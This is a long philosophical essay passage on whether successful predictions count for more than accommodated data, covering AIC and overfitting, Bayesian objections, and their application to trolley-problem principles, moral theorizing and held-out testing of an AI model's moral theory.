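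The discovery of argon seemed to threaten the periodic table, which had no place for such an element. Chemists added a column, and the enlarged table led to successful predictions of neon and other gases of the same family. Douglas and Magnus say that without these predictions, the new column would have looked like merely a way to save the table. Creationists who say that God made a young earth look old also protect their theory from contrary evidence, but this doesn't help geologists predict what they will find.

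The same question applies to amended moral rules. An exception for redirecting an existing threat reconciled the rule against using people with the loop case, but it also applies to cases without trolleys. Suppose a flood is heading for five people, and an engineer can divert it down a tunnel that leads back to them, where one man's body will block the water. The old rule forbids diverting the flood, and the amended rule permits it. If people on reflection judge it permissible, the amended rule has made a successful prediction; if they don't, the amendment fits only the loop case.

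Lakatos's criterion is harder to apply to a theory than to a single amendment. Allan notes that Lakatos admitted people can identify a programme's hard core only with hindsight. Moral philosophers could likewise disagree about what belongs to the core of Kantian ethics.

### Can evidence support a theory that someone built to fit it?

Some philosophers have held that a theory gets no support from facts its author built it to fit. Ronald Giere argued in 1984 that such facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". Colin Howson answered with an example. Someone draws a ticket from an urn of black and white tickets in an unknown proportion, putting it back each time, and gets black on 600 of 1,000 draws. She then proposes that about 60 per cent of the tickets are black. Although she built this hypothesis to fit the draws, they support it very well.

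Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, identifies the mistake in Giere's argument. Suppose a teacher averages her students' test scores and announces that the class average is 1,100. Her method would have produced a number that fitted the scores whatever they had been. But it doesn't follow that 1,100 would have fitted even if it were false, because the scores would then have had a different average.

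Mayo judges the evidence for a hypothesis by whether the hypothesis has passed a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were false. Novel predictions often provide severe tests, because a false theory would be unlikely to get a surprising result right, whereas searching data for a pattern often doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her example of a study that compared many features of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. If researchers check 100 unrelated pairs and report any correlation that chance would produce only one time in twenty, they should expect about five false discoveries. If they choose a hypothesis because it is among those five, it has passed only a very weak test, even though it fits the data.

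Worrall explains the difference between good and bad accommodation through free parameters. In the wave theory of light, the wavelength of sodium light is a free parameter because the theory does not specify it. A physicist can calculate it from the pattern of light and dark bands that sodium light makes after passing through two slits. The pattern supports the claim about the wavelength, but only for someone who already has other reasons to think that light is a wave. Once the physicist has fixed the wavelength, the theory implies what will happen in a one-slit experiment, and observing that result supports the wave theory itself.

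Copernicus's theory, for example, needed no adjustment to explain why the planets sometimes appear to move backwards against the stars. If the earth and the planets circle the sun, this follows directly, because the earth regularly passes other planets. Ptolemy, who put the earth at the centre, had to add extra circles to each planet's path to get the same result. Astronomers knew of the backward motion long before Copernicus, yet on Worrall's account it supports Copernicus's theory unconditionally and Ptolemy's only conditionally.

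Critics object that this discounts too much evidence. Schindler cites the standard model of particle physics, which has more than twenty parameters that physicists must set by experiment. It would be odd if none of those experiments supported the standard model itself.

### What a success reveals about the predictor

The philosopher Patrick Maher designed an example in which two cases differ only in the order of events. One person watches 99 coin tosses, which show no obvious pattern, then writes down the results and predicts that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another person writes down the same hundred results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. Nearly everyone would trust the second person more about the hundredth toss, although the two lists are identical.

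Maher's explanation is that the predictor probably has a reliable method. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)<sup>99</sup>, or about 1.6 in 10<sup>30</sup>. Suppose that before the tosses we gave her only a one-in-a-billion chance of having a reliable method. After 99 correct predictions, a reliable method is still more than 10<sup>20</sup> times as likely as luck. We learn nothing about the first person's method from the list, because anyone can copy down results.

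Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. It then hardly matters who predicted and who watched, because everyone can see the pattern and expects it to continue. In the original example, the predictor's success persuades us that there is a pattern we can't see. Eric Barnes, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on the debate, instead changed the number of people guessing. If enough people guess coin tosses, we should expect some of them to succeed by luck, so we trust a successful predictor much less.

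Roger White gives a more general argument about how people come to accept theories. A theorist's chosen theory may fit the data because she designed it to fit, or because her way of choosing theories reliably leads to the truth. If we know she designed it to fit, that already explains the match, so we don't need to suppose that her method is reliable. If she didn't, the match is evidence that it is. White compares her to an archer, whose hit is evidence of skill only if the target was already on the wall, rather than painted around the arrow afterward.

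White thinks this advantage would survive even if we knew all the evidence the theorist had. We might still be unsure how reliable her methods or our own are, and a run of successful predictions would help us judge. Most defenders of prediction make the weaker claim that a successful prediction is a sign of some other merit in the theory, and that we could ignore the prediction if we could see that merit directly.

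Peter Lipton's version of the argument is that a theorist can't fudge her theory to fit a result she doesn't know. Chemists once believed that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When some substances were found to gain weight as they burn, defenders of phlogiston proposed that it had negative weight. A theorist under pressure to save a theory may think such a repair is natural when her colleagues can see that it is forced. Knowing that she predicted a result therefore helps anyone who doesn't fully trust her judgement, or their own, about which repairs are natural.

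### Prediction as evidence against overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give the most precise account of what a successful prediction is a sign of. Data usually contain errors. Overfitting occurs when a theory fits the data so closely that it fits the errors too, and then predicts badly.

Suppose a spring stretches by 2 centimetres for every kilogram hung from it, but a student's ruler readings are each off by half a centimetre. With 1, 2 and 3 kilograms she reads 2.5, 3.5 and 6.5 centimetres. A parabola passes through all three points exactly, while the best straight line misses all three. At 4 kilograms the spring stretches 8 centimetres. The parabola predicts 11.5 and the line about 8.2, so the line predicts much better even though it fits the readings worse.

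The student can't see the true values, so she needs some way to tell when a curve fits too well. The Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike devised one in the 1970s, now called the Akaike Information Criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

k is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, L is the likelihood of its best version (how probable the data would be if that version were true), and ln is the natural logarithm. Lower scores are better, so a close fit improves the score and each extra parameter worsens it by 2. This penalty is needed because a model with more parameters can fit the errors in the data more closely, so its fit to the existing data exaggerates how well it will do on new data. Akaike proved that, under certain assumptions, subtracting k from ln L corrects for this exaggeration on average. Multiplying the result by −2 gives the formula above.

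A straight line has two parameters, its slope and its height. A fourth-degree curve has five. Suppose both are fitted to the same set of points:

| Model | k | ln L | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | −12 | 4 + 24 = 28 |
| Fourth-degree curve | 5 | −11 | 10 + 22 = 32 |

The curve fits better, with an ln L of −11 compared with the line's −12, so it makes the data about 2.7 times as probable. This lowers the curve's score by only 2, while its three extra parameters raise it by 6. The line therefore has the lower score, and we should expect it to predict better. The curve would have needed an ln L above −9 to score lower than the line.

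Hitchcock and Sober apply this to two imaginary scientists. Penny Predictor builds her theory from the first part of a set of data and then predicts the rest accurately. Annie Accommodator has all the data from the start and builds a theory that fits them. Whose theory we should expect to do better on future data depends on what we know about the two theories.

If Penny and Annie propose the same theory, its history makes no difference, because its predictions will be equally accurate whoever proposed it. If they propose different theories and we can work out both AIC scores, we should compare the scores and again ignore the history. But sometimes we don't know what the theories are, or how Penny and Annie arrived at them. Then Penny's success in predicting the second part of the data is evidence that she did not overfit the first part, since an overfitted theory would probably have failed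 on the second. Annie's good fit doesn't provide this evidence, because both a careful theory and an overfitted one would fit the data she already had.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the theorists in a field overfit, and that careful theories predict new data accurately 80 per cent of the time and overfitted ones 20 per cent. Penny's successful prediction then raises the chance that she was careful from 50 to 80 per cent. Suppose also that careful theories fit the data they were built from 95 per cent of the time, and overfitted ones always do. Annie's good fit then slightly lowers the chance that she was careful, to about 49 per cent.

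Annie may have balanced fit against simplicity, and if we know she did, we have no reason to distrust her. Hitchcock and Sober think accommodation is a poor method only when it lacks a safeguard against overfitting. In their example, Marsha measures her desk at 150 centimetres and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. She has accommodated a single observation, but nobody would ask her to predict the width first, because her model has only one parameter and there is almost no risk of overfitting.

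Douglas and Magnus doubt that AIC can replace prediction as often as this suggests. The formula depends on assumptions that it can't be used to test. Someone also has to decide which models belong together. A scientist could write a complicated curve with all but one of its numbers already filled in and call it a one-parameter model. And scientists can rarely count the parameters of a whole theory. Their example is Newtonian mechanics, which has a definite number of parameters for a particular system but not in general. When scientists can't use the formula, they have to rely more on whether a theory keeps predicting successfully.

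In machine learning, a model with many parameters can still predict well. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses "benign" overfitting, where a model fits noisy data exactly and still does well on new data. This weakens the case for judging such models by counting parameters, but there is just as much reason to test them on new data.

### Why should the order of events matter at all?

The economist John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" in 1921. He thought people confuse it with the credibility a theory gets from having an independent reason behind it. Someone who proposes a theory before seeing the data usually has such a reason, while someone who proposes it to fit the data may have none. If the theory was only a guess, it gains nothing from being proposed before the data were seen.

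Howson reached a similar conclusion using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence:

P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E)

By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a theory given some evidence depends on how probable the theory makes the evidence, and on how probable the theory and the evidence each were beforehand. The formula has no term for when or why someone thought of the theory.

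Howson can still explain why predictions look better than fits. Suppose two frameworks each start with a probability of 20 per cent. The first implies that a certain measurement will be exactly 7. The second has a parameter that allows any whole number from 1 to 10, all equally likely. The measurement is 7, so supporters of the second framework set their parameter to 7. This version fits perfectly, but its probability before the measurement was only 2 per cent, because it was one of ten equally likely versions. After the measurement, the first framework is still ten times as probable as the adjusted version of the second. This would be true even if someone had thought of both after the measurement.

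But a Bayesian can treat a theory's history as evidence too. Maher's Bayesian analysis of the coin tosses includes the fact that the predictor had not seen the results, because that fact bears on whether her method is reliable. History is irrelevant only if we already know how plausible the theory was beforehand and what it implies, and with real theories we often know neither very well. The formula alone has not settled the debate. Douglas and Magnus cite the historian Stephen Brush, who found that philosophers disagreed about whether Bayesian analysis favours novel predictions and about whether it should.

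Some recent accounts of prediction don't require novelty. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, asks whether we should trust general relativity less if Einstein had proposed it after astronomers observed starlight bending around the sun. The theory and the evidence would be the same, so it seems strange that timing should matter. Syrjänen would judge a theory by its own predictive performance, including how specific its predictions are and how wide a range of facts they cover. The test is whether results follow from the theory or have to be added by hand. Worrall defends a related view in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, arguing that Maher has not found any scientifically important way in which it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first.

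This approach explains well what is wrong with the shopping list of moral verdicts described earlier. The list's author has to add every verdict separately, so none follows from anything more general. That is a defect whether or not the verdicts were new to her.

Syrjänen also thinks that predictivists tend to overlook prediction's own risks. When many people propose competing theories, some will predict correctly by luck, as in Barnes's community of coin guessers. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that accommodation can even be better evidence than prediction in one respect, because a scientist who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to manipulate the data to match. Data that existed before the theory are less open to this suspicion.

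These objections are strongest against the claim that prediction is valuable in itself. They are much weaker against Hitchcock and Sober, who already agree that prediction has no further value once we can check a theory for overfitting directly.

### A moral theory whose making nobody can inspect

We usually couldn't check a moral theory proposed by an AI model in this way. People could see whether its principles were short, but they couldn't easily see how many other principles the model had tried and rejected, or which verdicts had led it to define a term such as "harm" the way it did. They also couldn't calculate an AIC score, because moral principles don't normally assign probabilities to verdicts and there is no agreed way to count the adjustable parts of a rule against using people.

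So an AI's theory is like Penny's when we don't know how she built it, and success on novel cases is informative for the reason Hitchcock and Sober give. Such success is evidence that the theory doesn't merely reproduce the peculiarities of the verdicts it came from. Success on the original cases can't provide this evidence. Schmidt (2023) explains in *Testing for Overfitting* that the usual statistical guarantees don't apply when someone evaluates a model on the data used to train it. Those guarantees assume that the model doesn't depend on the test data, but a model does depend on its training data.

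Suppose the theory matches 98 per cent of the verdicts the model learned from. If it also matches 45 of 50 held-out verdicts, or 90 per cent, its accuracy has dropped only a little. If the 50 cases were drawn at random, we could expect its true rate to lie roughly between 80 and 97 per cent. If it matches only 30 of the 50, much of its original fit was probably overfitting. The credit a theory deserves for matching 90 per cent also depends on the cases. Anyone could predict that people will condemn torturing a child for fun, so a theory deserves little credit for doing so. It deserves more for correctly predicting verdicts that rival theories get wrong, and verdicts on cases that differ in kind from those the model learned from, rather than on trolley problems with superficial details changed.

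The developers also have to settle on one theory before they look at the held-out verdicts. If a model produces 1,000 sets of principles that do no better than coin tosses, about one will match ten out of ten yes-or-no verdicts by chance. Picking that one and reporting its perfect score would be like the infant-care researchers reporting only their best correlations. The developers must also make sure that neither the cases nor close copies of them were in the model's training data. They can answer Dellsén's worry by collecting the verdicts before anyone knows what the theory implies.

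If researchers could later trace exactly how the model arrived at its principles, they could look for overfitting themselves, and the successful predictions would matter less. White would still give the predictions some weight as evidence that the model's way of choosing theories is reliable.

Suppose that, after the test, a philosopher writes a deontically equivalent twin of the AI's theory. The twin predicted nothing, because its author knew the results, but on Hitchcock and Sober's account this doesn't count against it. The twin will predict future verdicts exactly as well as the original. If the test showed that the original was not overfitted, it showed the same about the twin. White's argument might favour the original, since the philosopher designed the twin to match, while the model had to find the principles without seeing the answers. But the test is evidence only that the model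 is good at finding the right verdicts. To prefer the original theory's explanation of why acts are wrong, we would need some reason to think that such a model is also good at finding the right explanations.

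## Are moral theories overfitted to the cases they were built on?

Moral philosophers mostly work the way Annie Accommodator does, fitting principles to verdicts they already accept. A scientist who worked like this would worry about overfitting. In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers argues that moral philosophers should worry too, and that they have no accepted practice for guarding against it. Timothy Williamson had already made a similar complaint about other parts of philosophy. His case studies come from metaphysics, epistemology and the philosophy of language, according to Greco's *Timothy Williamson, Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2025).

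### Moral models

Powers uses "moral law" to mean a true principle without exceptions that helps make acts right or wrong. A moral model is only a tool for prediction. Its user enters the descriptive facts of a case, such as how many people are on each track, and gets a prediction about what is right or wrong. A model can be useful without being a law. Biologists may have no law of cell membranes, but they can use a model to predict what will get into a cell.

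Powers gives the example of a utilitarian who believes the right act is the one that actually does the most good. Nobody can foresee every consequence, so she relies on the rule "do what you can expect to do the most good". She thinks the rule usually picks out the right act, but she doesn't think it makes the act right.

A model therefore yields verdicts but need not explain them, whereas Baumann expects a moral theory to do both. Powers hopes that good models will also help people find the laws, because the true laws must agree with every correct prediction. That requirement would rule out some theories, but none of Parfit's three.

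The example of an overfitted model comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that people must always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. This principle makes no distinction between the sexes, and marriages in which the wife is subordinate seem to violate it. Yet Kant defended such marriages by appealing to the "superiority of the husband to the wife". Powers does not claim to know how Kant reached this view. But a theorist could get the same result by noticing that everyone around them accepted unequal marriages and adding a clause to the principle to allow such marriages.

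Powers finds four faults in models built this way. The new clause is ad hoc, so people give the model too much credit for fitting the verdict. A theorist who adds clauses freely can fit anything, which makes the fit uninformative. The model also predicts badly, because if husbands are superior to wives, unequal pay and inequality in public life look acceptable too. Finally, the model doesn't help anyone notice a bad verdict, whereas a stricter model would have clashed with the prevailing view of marriage and might have led somebody to question it.

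These are real faults, but they probably don't all come from overfitting. The student's errors in measuring the spring were random, so a curve that copied them predicted new readings badly. But nearly everyone around Kant made the same error about wives. If someone in the 1790s had tested his clause by asking his neighbours about women's pay or public office, it would probably have predicted their answers well. Powers can call those predictions wrong because people now judge differently. A held-out test can detect that a theory has copied random errors, but not that it has copied a prejudice shared by the people who supply the new verdicts.

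### From Foot's tram to Kamm's tractor

The trolley literature is the clearest record of moral philosophers revising a principle one case at a time, and Powers considers it especially risky. Lakatos asked whether a change to a scientific theory predicted anything new or only accommodated the last counterexample, and we can ask the same about each revision to a moral principle.

The British philosopher Philippa Foot started the discussion in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), where she imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can steer it away from five people and towards one. Most people think he may, but that a surgeon may not kill a healthy man for his organs. The traditional explanation, the doctrine of double effect, was that the surgeon intends the death while the driver only foresees it. It forbids people to intend a death, even as a means to something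 better, but allows a greater good to outweigh a death they merely foresee.

*Who Turned the Trolley?* (Kamm 2013) describes the new case Foot used against this explanation. A doctor can save five patients with a gas that will also kill a bystander who cannot be moved. Nobody intends the bystander's death, so the doctrine of double effect allows the doctor to use the gas, but Foot thought the doctor may not use it.

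She proposed instead that the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to save. The driver must kill either five people or one, so he may kill the one. The surgeon and the doctor with the gas must each either kill one person or let five die, so they must let the five die. This was a good revision because it explained all three verdicts with a distinction that people already drew elsewhere, and it had a consequence nobody had tested.

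Thomson tested Foot's principle with the case of a bystander at the switch. The bystander would kill one person by turning the trolley but would only let five die by doing nothing, so the principle forbids him to turn it. Thomson judged that he may turn it.

She also imagined a surgeon whose five patients need organs because he poisoned them. If he lets them die, he will have killed five people, so if killing five is worse than killing one, it seems he should cut up the healthy man. Thomson thought he plainly may not. She suggested on Foot's behalf that the principle applies only when someone must choose between two things he could do now, one of which would kill five people and the other one person. This gives the right answer about the surgeon, because he has already poisoned the five. But Thomson admitted that she could not yet explain why the present tense should matter so much.

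That amendment also had an untested consequence, even though it looks like pure absorption. Kamm imagines a driver who can stop his trolley only by pressing a button that topples a man off a bridge into its path. The driver must choose between killing five people now and killing one now, so under the amended rule, he should press the button, but Kamm thinks pressing it is impermissible.

Thomson also considered the rule against using a person as a means and rejected it because of the loop case. Kamm then tried the idea that turning the trolley is permissible because the one man would face the same threat as the five, in the same way. This rules out toppling the man or stopping the trolley with a bomb that kills a bystander. But suppose the five are on a turntable, and a bystander can swing them out of the trolley's path, but their weight in the new spot will start a rockslide that kills someone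 else. Kamm thinks the bystander is permitted to do this, although the five never faced the rocks.

Her next proposal, the Principle of Permissible Harm, depends on how the rescue works. When a trolley turns away from five people, its turning amounts to their being saved, because nothing else has to happen for them to be safe from it. A bomb set off to move the trolley is a mere means of saving them, because the explosion only causes the turn. Roughly, the principle allows a lesser harm that results from people's being saved, or from something that amounts to their being saved. It forbids a harm that comes directly from a mere means of saving them, and it forbids using such a means to cause a harm that the rescue requires.

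This principle also applies to cases very different from the trolley cases. Suppose five people with organ failure can cure themselves by harmless means, but their normal breathing will then stir up germs that kill someone else. The principle allows them to cure themselves because their being well causes the harm, and Kamm agrees that they may. The rule against creating new threats, which did best on the loop and trapdoor cases, seems to forbid it.

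The loop case was harder to fit, because turning the trolley away does not by itself make the five safe. Kamm again sets aside the new danger that the turn creates and asks only whether the five are free of the dangers they would have faced without the turn. In the loop they are. To show that this distinction matters, she adds a tractor also heading for the five and supposes that the turned trolley will hit a man whose body will stop the tractor. The five would have faced the tractor without the turn, so the principle does not allow the turn. Kamm says only that there may be a moral difference between this case and the loop.

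In Tractor Case II, Kamm changes what stops the tractor. The trolley still kills the man, but it now stops the tractor by pressing a switch as it turns away. The five are still in danger from the tractor when the trolley leaves them, so turning the trolley does not meet the principle's condition. Yet Kamm thinks turning it is permissible. She blames the failure on having generalized from "too narrow a set of cases".

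| Principle | New case | What the principle implies | The critic's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double effect | Gas | permitted | forbidden (Foot) |
| Killing is worse than letting die | Bystander | forbidden | permitted (Thomson, 1985) |
| Do not use a person as a means | Loop | forbidden | permitted (Thomson, 1985) |
| Same threat, same relation to it | Turntable | forbidden | permitted (Kamm) |
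| Principle of Permissible Harm | Tractor Case II | forbidden | permitted (Kamm) |

Kamm suggests applying the strict condition only when the man must be hit for the rescue to produce the good. It would not apply when his death is a side effect or only preserves what the agent has already achieved. Her suggestion applies beyond tractors, whenever someone removes one of several dangers and harmless means deal with the rest. But all the new verdicts concern cases much like the one that prompted it. In *The Trolley Problem Mysteries on Trial* (2016), Kamm describes further variations, including a Principle of Productive Purity. She has since defended a Doctrine of Productive Purity with seven principles.

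Philosophers in this debate tested their principles on new cases and gave up those that failed, but the record contains few successes. Kamm's breathing case may be one, but she had been refining versions of the principle since the 1980s, and readers can't tell which cases had already shaped it. The person who invented a case usually also supplied the verdict, knowing what each principle implied. Kamm deserves credit for reporting verdicts against her own principle, but a test whose judges hadn't seen the theory would be much stronger.

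Even the verdicts changed. In 2008 Thomson decided that the bystander may not turn the trolley. As Kamm reports, she imagined a bystander who could also turn it onto himself. She argued that he may not make someone else bear the burden of a good deed when he could bear it himself, and that he does not have to give up his life, so he may let the five die. Thomson concluded that a bystander who lacks this option may not turn the trolley either, and she went back to Foot's principle. If her later view was right, philosophers had spent more than twenty years fitting principles to a mistaken verdict.

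Kamm rejects the argument. She also disputes Thomson's explanation of why people make the supposed mistake, which is that merely turning a trolley does not seem like a drastic assault on anyone. Kamm imagines a bystander who can save the five by turning a second trolley into the first, although the second will run someone over on the way. This too is merely turning a trolley, but she doubts that people would accept it. A survey could check this prediction, but Kamm relies on her own expectation.

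### Kamm's defence of the method

Kamm compares invented cases to scientific experiments. A philosopher designs a case so that one theory permits an act and another forbids it, which is why the cases look artificial.

Voorhoeve (2009, *In Search of the Deep Structure of Morality*) asked Kamm why anyone should give up an important principle because of a possibly tentative response to an imaginary loop of track. She replied that we don't know what believing a principle amounts to until we have tried it on various cases. The loop case may show that turning the trolley does not violate the principle.

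Kamm also said that varying the cases protects people from overgeneralizing. Suppose a hospital has one organ and must choose between a janitor and a doctor who would save five other people. Kamm thinks the hospital should not favour the doctor, which suggests a rule against ever choosing patients for their usefulness. But suppose someone has several organs to distribute and is too weak to cross a river to five of the people who need them. Two other patients are on the near side, and one of them, if given an organ, would become strong enough to take the remaining organs across. Kamm thinks it is permissible to favour that patient, which would make the rule suggested by the first case too broad.

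So Kamm worries that a theory will be too crude for its subject, while Powers worries that it will be too elaborate. Powers writes that the risk of overfitting grows with the number of cases philosophers fit their models to, but this isn't true in general. If the number of adjustable parts stays the same, more data make overfitting less likely, which is why three hundred readings of a spring are safer than three. The risk grows when philosophers add a new clause for each new case. This has happened in some of the trolley literature, but Foot's principle explained the gas case without an extra clause.

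As another safeguard against overfitting, Kamm requires a principle to express a morally important idea as well as fit her judgements. She suggests, for example, that permissible harms substitute one person for others, whereas impermissible harms subordinate one person to others. A clause about tractors is unlikely to pass this test unless a deeper idea explains it. But the test is easy to relax. Kamm told Voorhoeve that when a principle fits her judgements but seems unimportant, her next thought is that she must be missing something. The philosopher Baruch Brody once told her that he trusted the judgements more than any deeper theory about them.

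The safeguard works better when the deeper idea also has implications for new cases. Some philosophers had said that a person may not kill one to prevent five killings because the one killing would be hers and the five would be someone else's. Kamm noticed that if the same person had planted a bomb that was about to kill the five, all the killings would be hers, so this explanation implies that she may kill one person to stop the bomb. Kamm judged that she may not. Kamm looked instead to the status of the victims for an explanation, and argued that people are highly inviolable. This is how a prediction should work in ethics, except that the same person made both the prediction and the judgement.

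### Fewer cases, or cases held back

Powers recommends being more selective about which cases a model has to fit, and suggests giving priority to cases that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation. Telling philosophers to fit models only to the correct verdicts would not help, since this amounts to telling them to get better at ethics.

The inspiration is Gettier cases, counterexamples from the theory of knowledge in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck. Powers asks undergraduates to invent their own and finds that small groups almost always succeed within five minutes, so the cases must have something simple in common. Similarly, the rule "harm one to save many" generates both the bystander's switch and the man on the footbridge, so a model built for one should also be judged on the other. Powers doubts that the rule generates the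 Tractor Cases, so if a model gives a bad answer about them, the mistake may be in applying it to them.

Dropping strange cases would have saved a great deal of work and reduces the risk of overfitting, but it has two drawbacks. First, someone who turns a trolley in a Tractor Case also harms one to save many, so it isn't clear why the rule leaves those cases out. Unless a theorist fixes the boundary before seeing the verdicts, she can exclude any case that counts against her theory. Second, strange cases, like the loop and the trapdoor, are often the only ones on which rival theories disagree, so a philosopher who drops them may be unable to choose between the theories.

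Powers accepts part of this. A moral law would have to give the right answer about tractors too, so the restriction suits only people who want a useful model. Some peculiar cases may also matter for other reasons.

The standard remedy in science is to test a theory on held-out cases. Powers doubts that this suits ethics, because it isn't obvious which cases to hold back or whether there are enough good ones to spare. By Powers's count, the index of Kamm's 2022 book lists 25 cases under "trolley problem". Suppose philosophers had held back five of them. A principle that is right 90 per cent of the time would have a 59 per cent chance of matching all five, and one that is right 70 per cent of the time would have a 17 per cent chance. A perfect score would therefore be only weak evidence that a principle was the better of the two. With 50 held-out cases, the principles would match about 45 and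 35, and the better one would rarely fail to score higher.

Philosophers can invent new cases almost without limit, as the tractor case shows, but considered verdicts on them are harder to get. A researcher could choose which cases to hold back by drawing them at random from a list compiled in advance. Holding cases back works better with a machine than with a philosopher, because developers can keep cases out of a model's training data, but a philosopher who works on trolley problems can't forget the loop case.

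Powers also points out that a forecaster who predicts cloud can check by looking at the sky, but nobody can observe whether a bystander is permitted to turn a trolley. A held-out test can only compare a moral theory's predictions with considered verdicts.

### Noisy intuitions and simple principles

Another way to prevent overfitting is to prefer simple theories. Powers would use simplicity only to break ties between models that are otherwise equally good. The economist Robin Hanson gives it a larger role in *Why Health Is Not Special* (2002), which treats reflective equilibrium as curve-fitting, with intuitions as the data points and sets of principles as the curves. To evaluate a set of principles, a theorist multiplies its prior probability by the probability of the intuitions given those principles. To estimate the second probability, she needs a view about how often intuitions are wrong.

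Take 20 intuitions, a complex theory that matches all of them, and a simple one that matches 16. If each intuition has the same independent chance *e* of being wrong, the complex theory makes the whole set ((1 − *e*)/*e*)<sup>4</sup> times as probable as the simple theory does. Suppose also that the simple theory seemed 1,000 times as probable at the start. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Chance that an intuition is wrong | Advantage of the complex theory in fit | Theory that comes out ahead |
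|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | about 130,000 to 1 | complex, by about 130 to 1 |
| 30 per cent | about 30 to 1 | simple, by about 34 to 1 |

The more error we expect in intuitions, the better the simple theory does. This helps explain how two people with the same intuitions can reach different theories. Hanson thinks intuitions about health care are especially unreliable, so he would find principles that fit intuitions on other subjects and apply them to health. He adds that someone who distrusted intuitions very broadly might end up with something as simple as utilitarianism.

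The calculation assumes that errors in different intuitions are independent. Simplicity does little to correct an error that everybody shares, since "husbands rank above wives" is itself a simple principle. Hanson allows for correlated errors and looks for them by examining where intuitions come from. He distrusts intuitions that arose by historical accident, or that favour a person's own group without the person noticing. Brophy (2009), in *Moral Intuitions in Reflective Equilibrium*, similarly proposes filtering out intuitions with suspect causes before fitting any principles. These methods have a better chance of catching Kant's mistake than a preference for short theories does.

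W. D. Ross had much more confidence in ordinary moral convictions. He believed in several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not injuring people, with no single principle behind them. In a passage Zhao quotes in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, Ross wrote that "loyalty to the facts" is worth more than "a hastily reached simplicity". He thought the basic duties were as self-evident as mathematical axioms. In Hanson's terms, Ross put the chance of error close to zero, so almost no amount of simplicity could make up for a poor fit.

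Douglas Portmore, who defends consequentializing, goes further and denies that simplicity is an explanatory virtue at all. He recognizes four such virtues: modesty, coherence, unifying power and predictive power. He also thinks that a moral theory should neither overfit nor underfit the data. These views are consistent because a theory with fewer adjustable parts has less room to reproduce errors in the data, so simplicity can help it predict well without being valuable in itself.

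People who praise simple theories often confuse the idea that simplicity guards against fitting noise with the idea that simple theories are more likely to be true because reality itself is likely to be simple. Suppose a spring stiffens slightly as it stretches, so that the true relation between weight and length is a gentle curve. With three rough readings, a straight line will probably still predict new readings better than a parabola that passes through all three points, because the parabola fits the errors in the readings too. With three hundred readings, the parabola will usually predict better, since the errors matter less and the true relation is curved.

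Even if morality is as untidy as Ross thought, a tidier theory could predict new verdicts better while the known verdicts are few and unreliable. If a machine's short list of principles beat Ross's duties on held-out cases, that would be a reason to use the list for predictions, but a much weaker reason to think that morality has only a few principles.

### Does a preference for simple theories assume moral facts?

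Many philosophers go further than guarding against noise and reject large numbers of ordinary judgements for a simpler, more unified theory, as utilitarians do. Zhao calls this radical moral theorizing and argues that its most natural justification assumes there are moral truths for a theory to match.

Zhao starts with two students who hand in identical essays. They are far more likely to have worked together than to have written the same words by chance, so we prefer the explanation with one cause. Zhao applies similar reasoning to duties. Suppose there are ten kinds of act, each of which might or might not be wrong. If there are many unrelated duties, and we know nothing else, there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible combinations, and only one matches our judgements. If instead a single feature makes acts wrong, and there are 20 candidates for that feature, there are at most 20 possible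 combinations. If one of these matches, our judgements are about 50 times as probable given a single feature as they are given many unrelated duties.

Howson used this argument to explain why a theory that implies a measurement beats one with an adjustable parameter. It also shows that theorists may overrule ordinary judgements when those judgements are likely enough to be wrong and the truth is likely enough to be simple. Zhao uses it to explain why moral realists disagree about theory. Ross trusted ordinary judgements and produced a conservative list of duties, while Michael Huemer, a realist who thinks that many intuitions come from bias, favours a more revisionary approach.

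However, this argument depends heavily on the figure of 20. For any list of wrong acts, we can invent a feature that they all share, such as "being an injury, a broken promise or an act of ingratitude". If we count features like that, there are as many features as combinations, and the single-feature hypothesis loses its advantage. To exclude them, we need a reason to expect wrong-making features to be natural and unified, which is very close to assuming that morality is simple.

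Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths in any demanding sense. Some of them hold that moral claims express attitudes, others that all such claims are untrue. Zhao considers what else could justify them in revising ordinary judgements for the sake of simplicity, and rejects three suggestions:

- Simple theories are easier to use. Zhao replies that people make most everyday moral judgements without effort, while a utilitarian may face very complicated calculations. Nor is there any clear way to decide how many judgements a gain in convenience is worth.
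- It is unfair to treat acts differently without a deeper reason. Shelly Kagan rejects "dangling distinctions", which no more general principle explains, and counts the distinction between doing harm and allowing it among them. Zhao replies that most people accept some of these distinctions on reflection. Every chain of explanation also ends somewhere, so even Kagan needs one distinction that dangles.
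- Some philosophers simply like unified principles. Jonathan Bennett said that his own taste for general principles came from a wish to be "whole and interconnected". Zhao answers that a personal taste cannot justify blaming other people who do not share it.

Some anti-realists could also try to use the argument about probabilities. Quasi-realists, who think that moral claims express attitudes but still want to speak of moral truth, could say that they have degrees of belief in moral claims and update them like anyone else. Zhao is pessimistic about this move, though he does not claim to prove that it fails. The strength of a person's disapproval seems to correspond to how wrong an act is, not to how sure the person is that it is wrong. Nicholas Makins has suggested that degrees of moral belief could instead correspond to how unambivalent a person's attitudes are, but Zhao replies that it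 would still be unclear why ambivalence should obey the rules of probability.

His conclusion is narrower than it may sound, because he uses "realist" to include even people who think moral truths depend on human attitudes. For example, someone who holds that an act is wrong if everyone would condemn it after ideal reflection can use his argument for simplicity.

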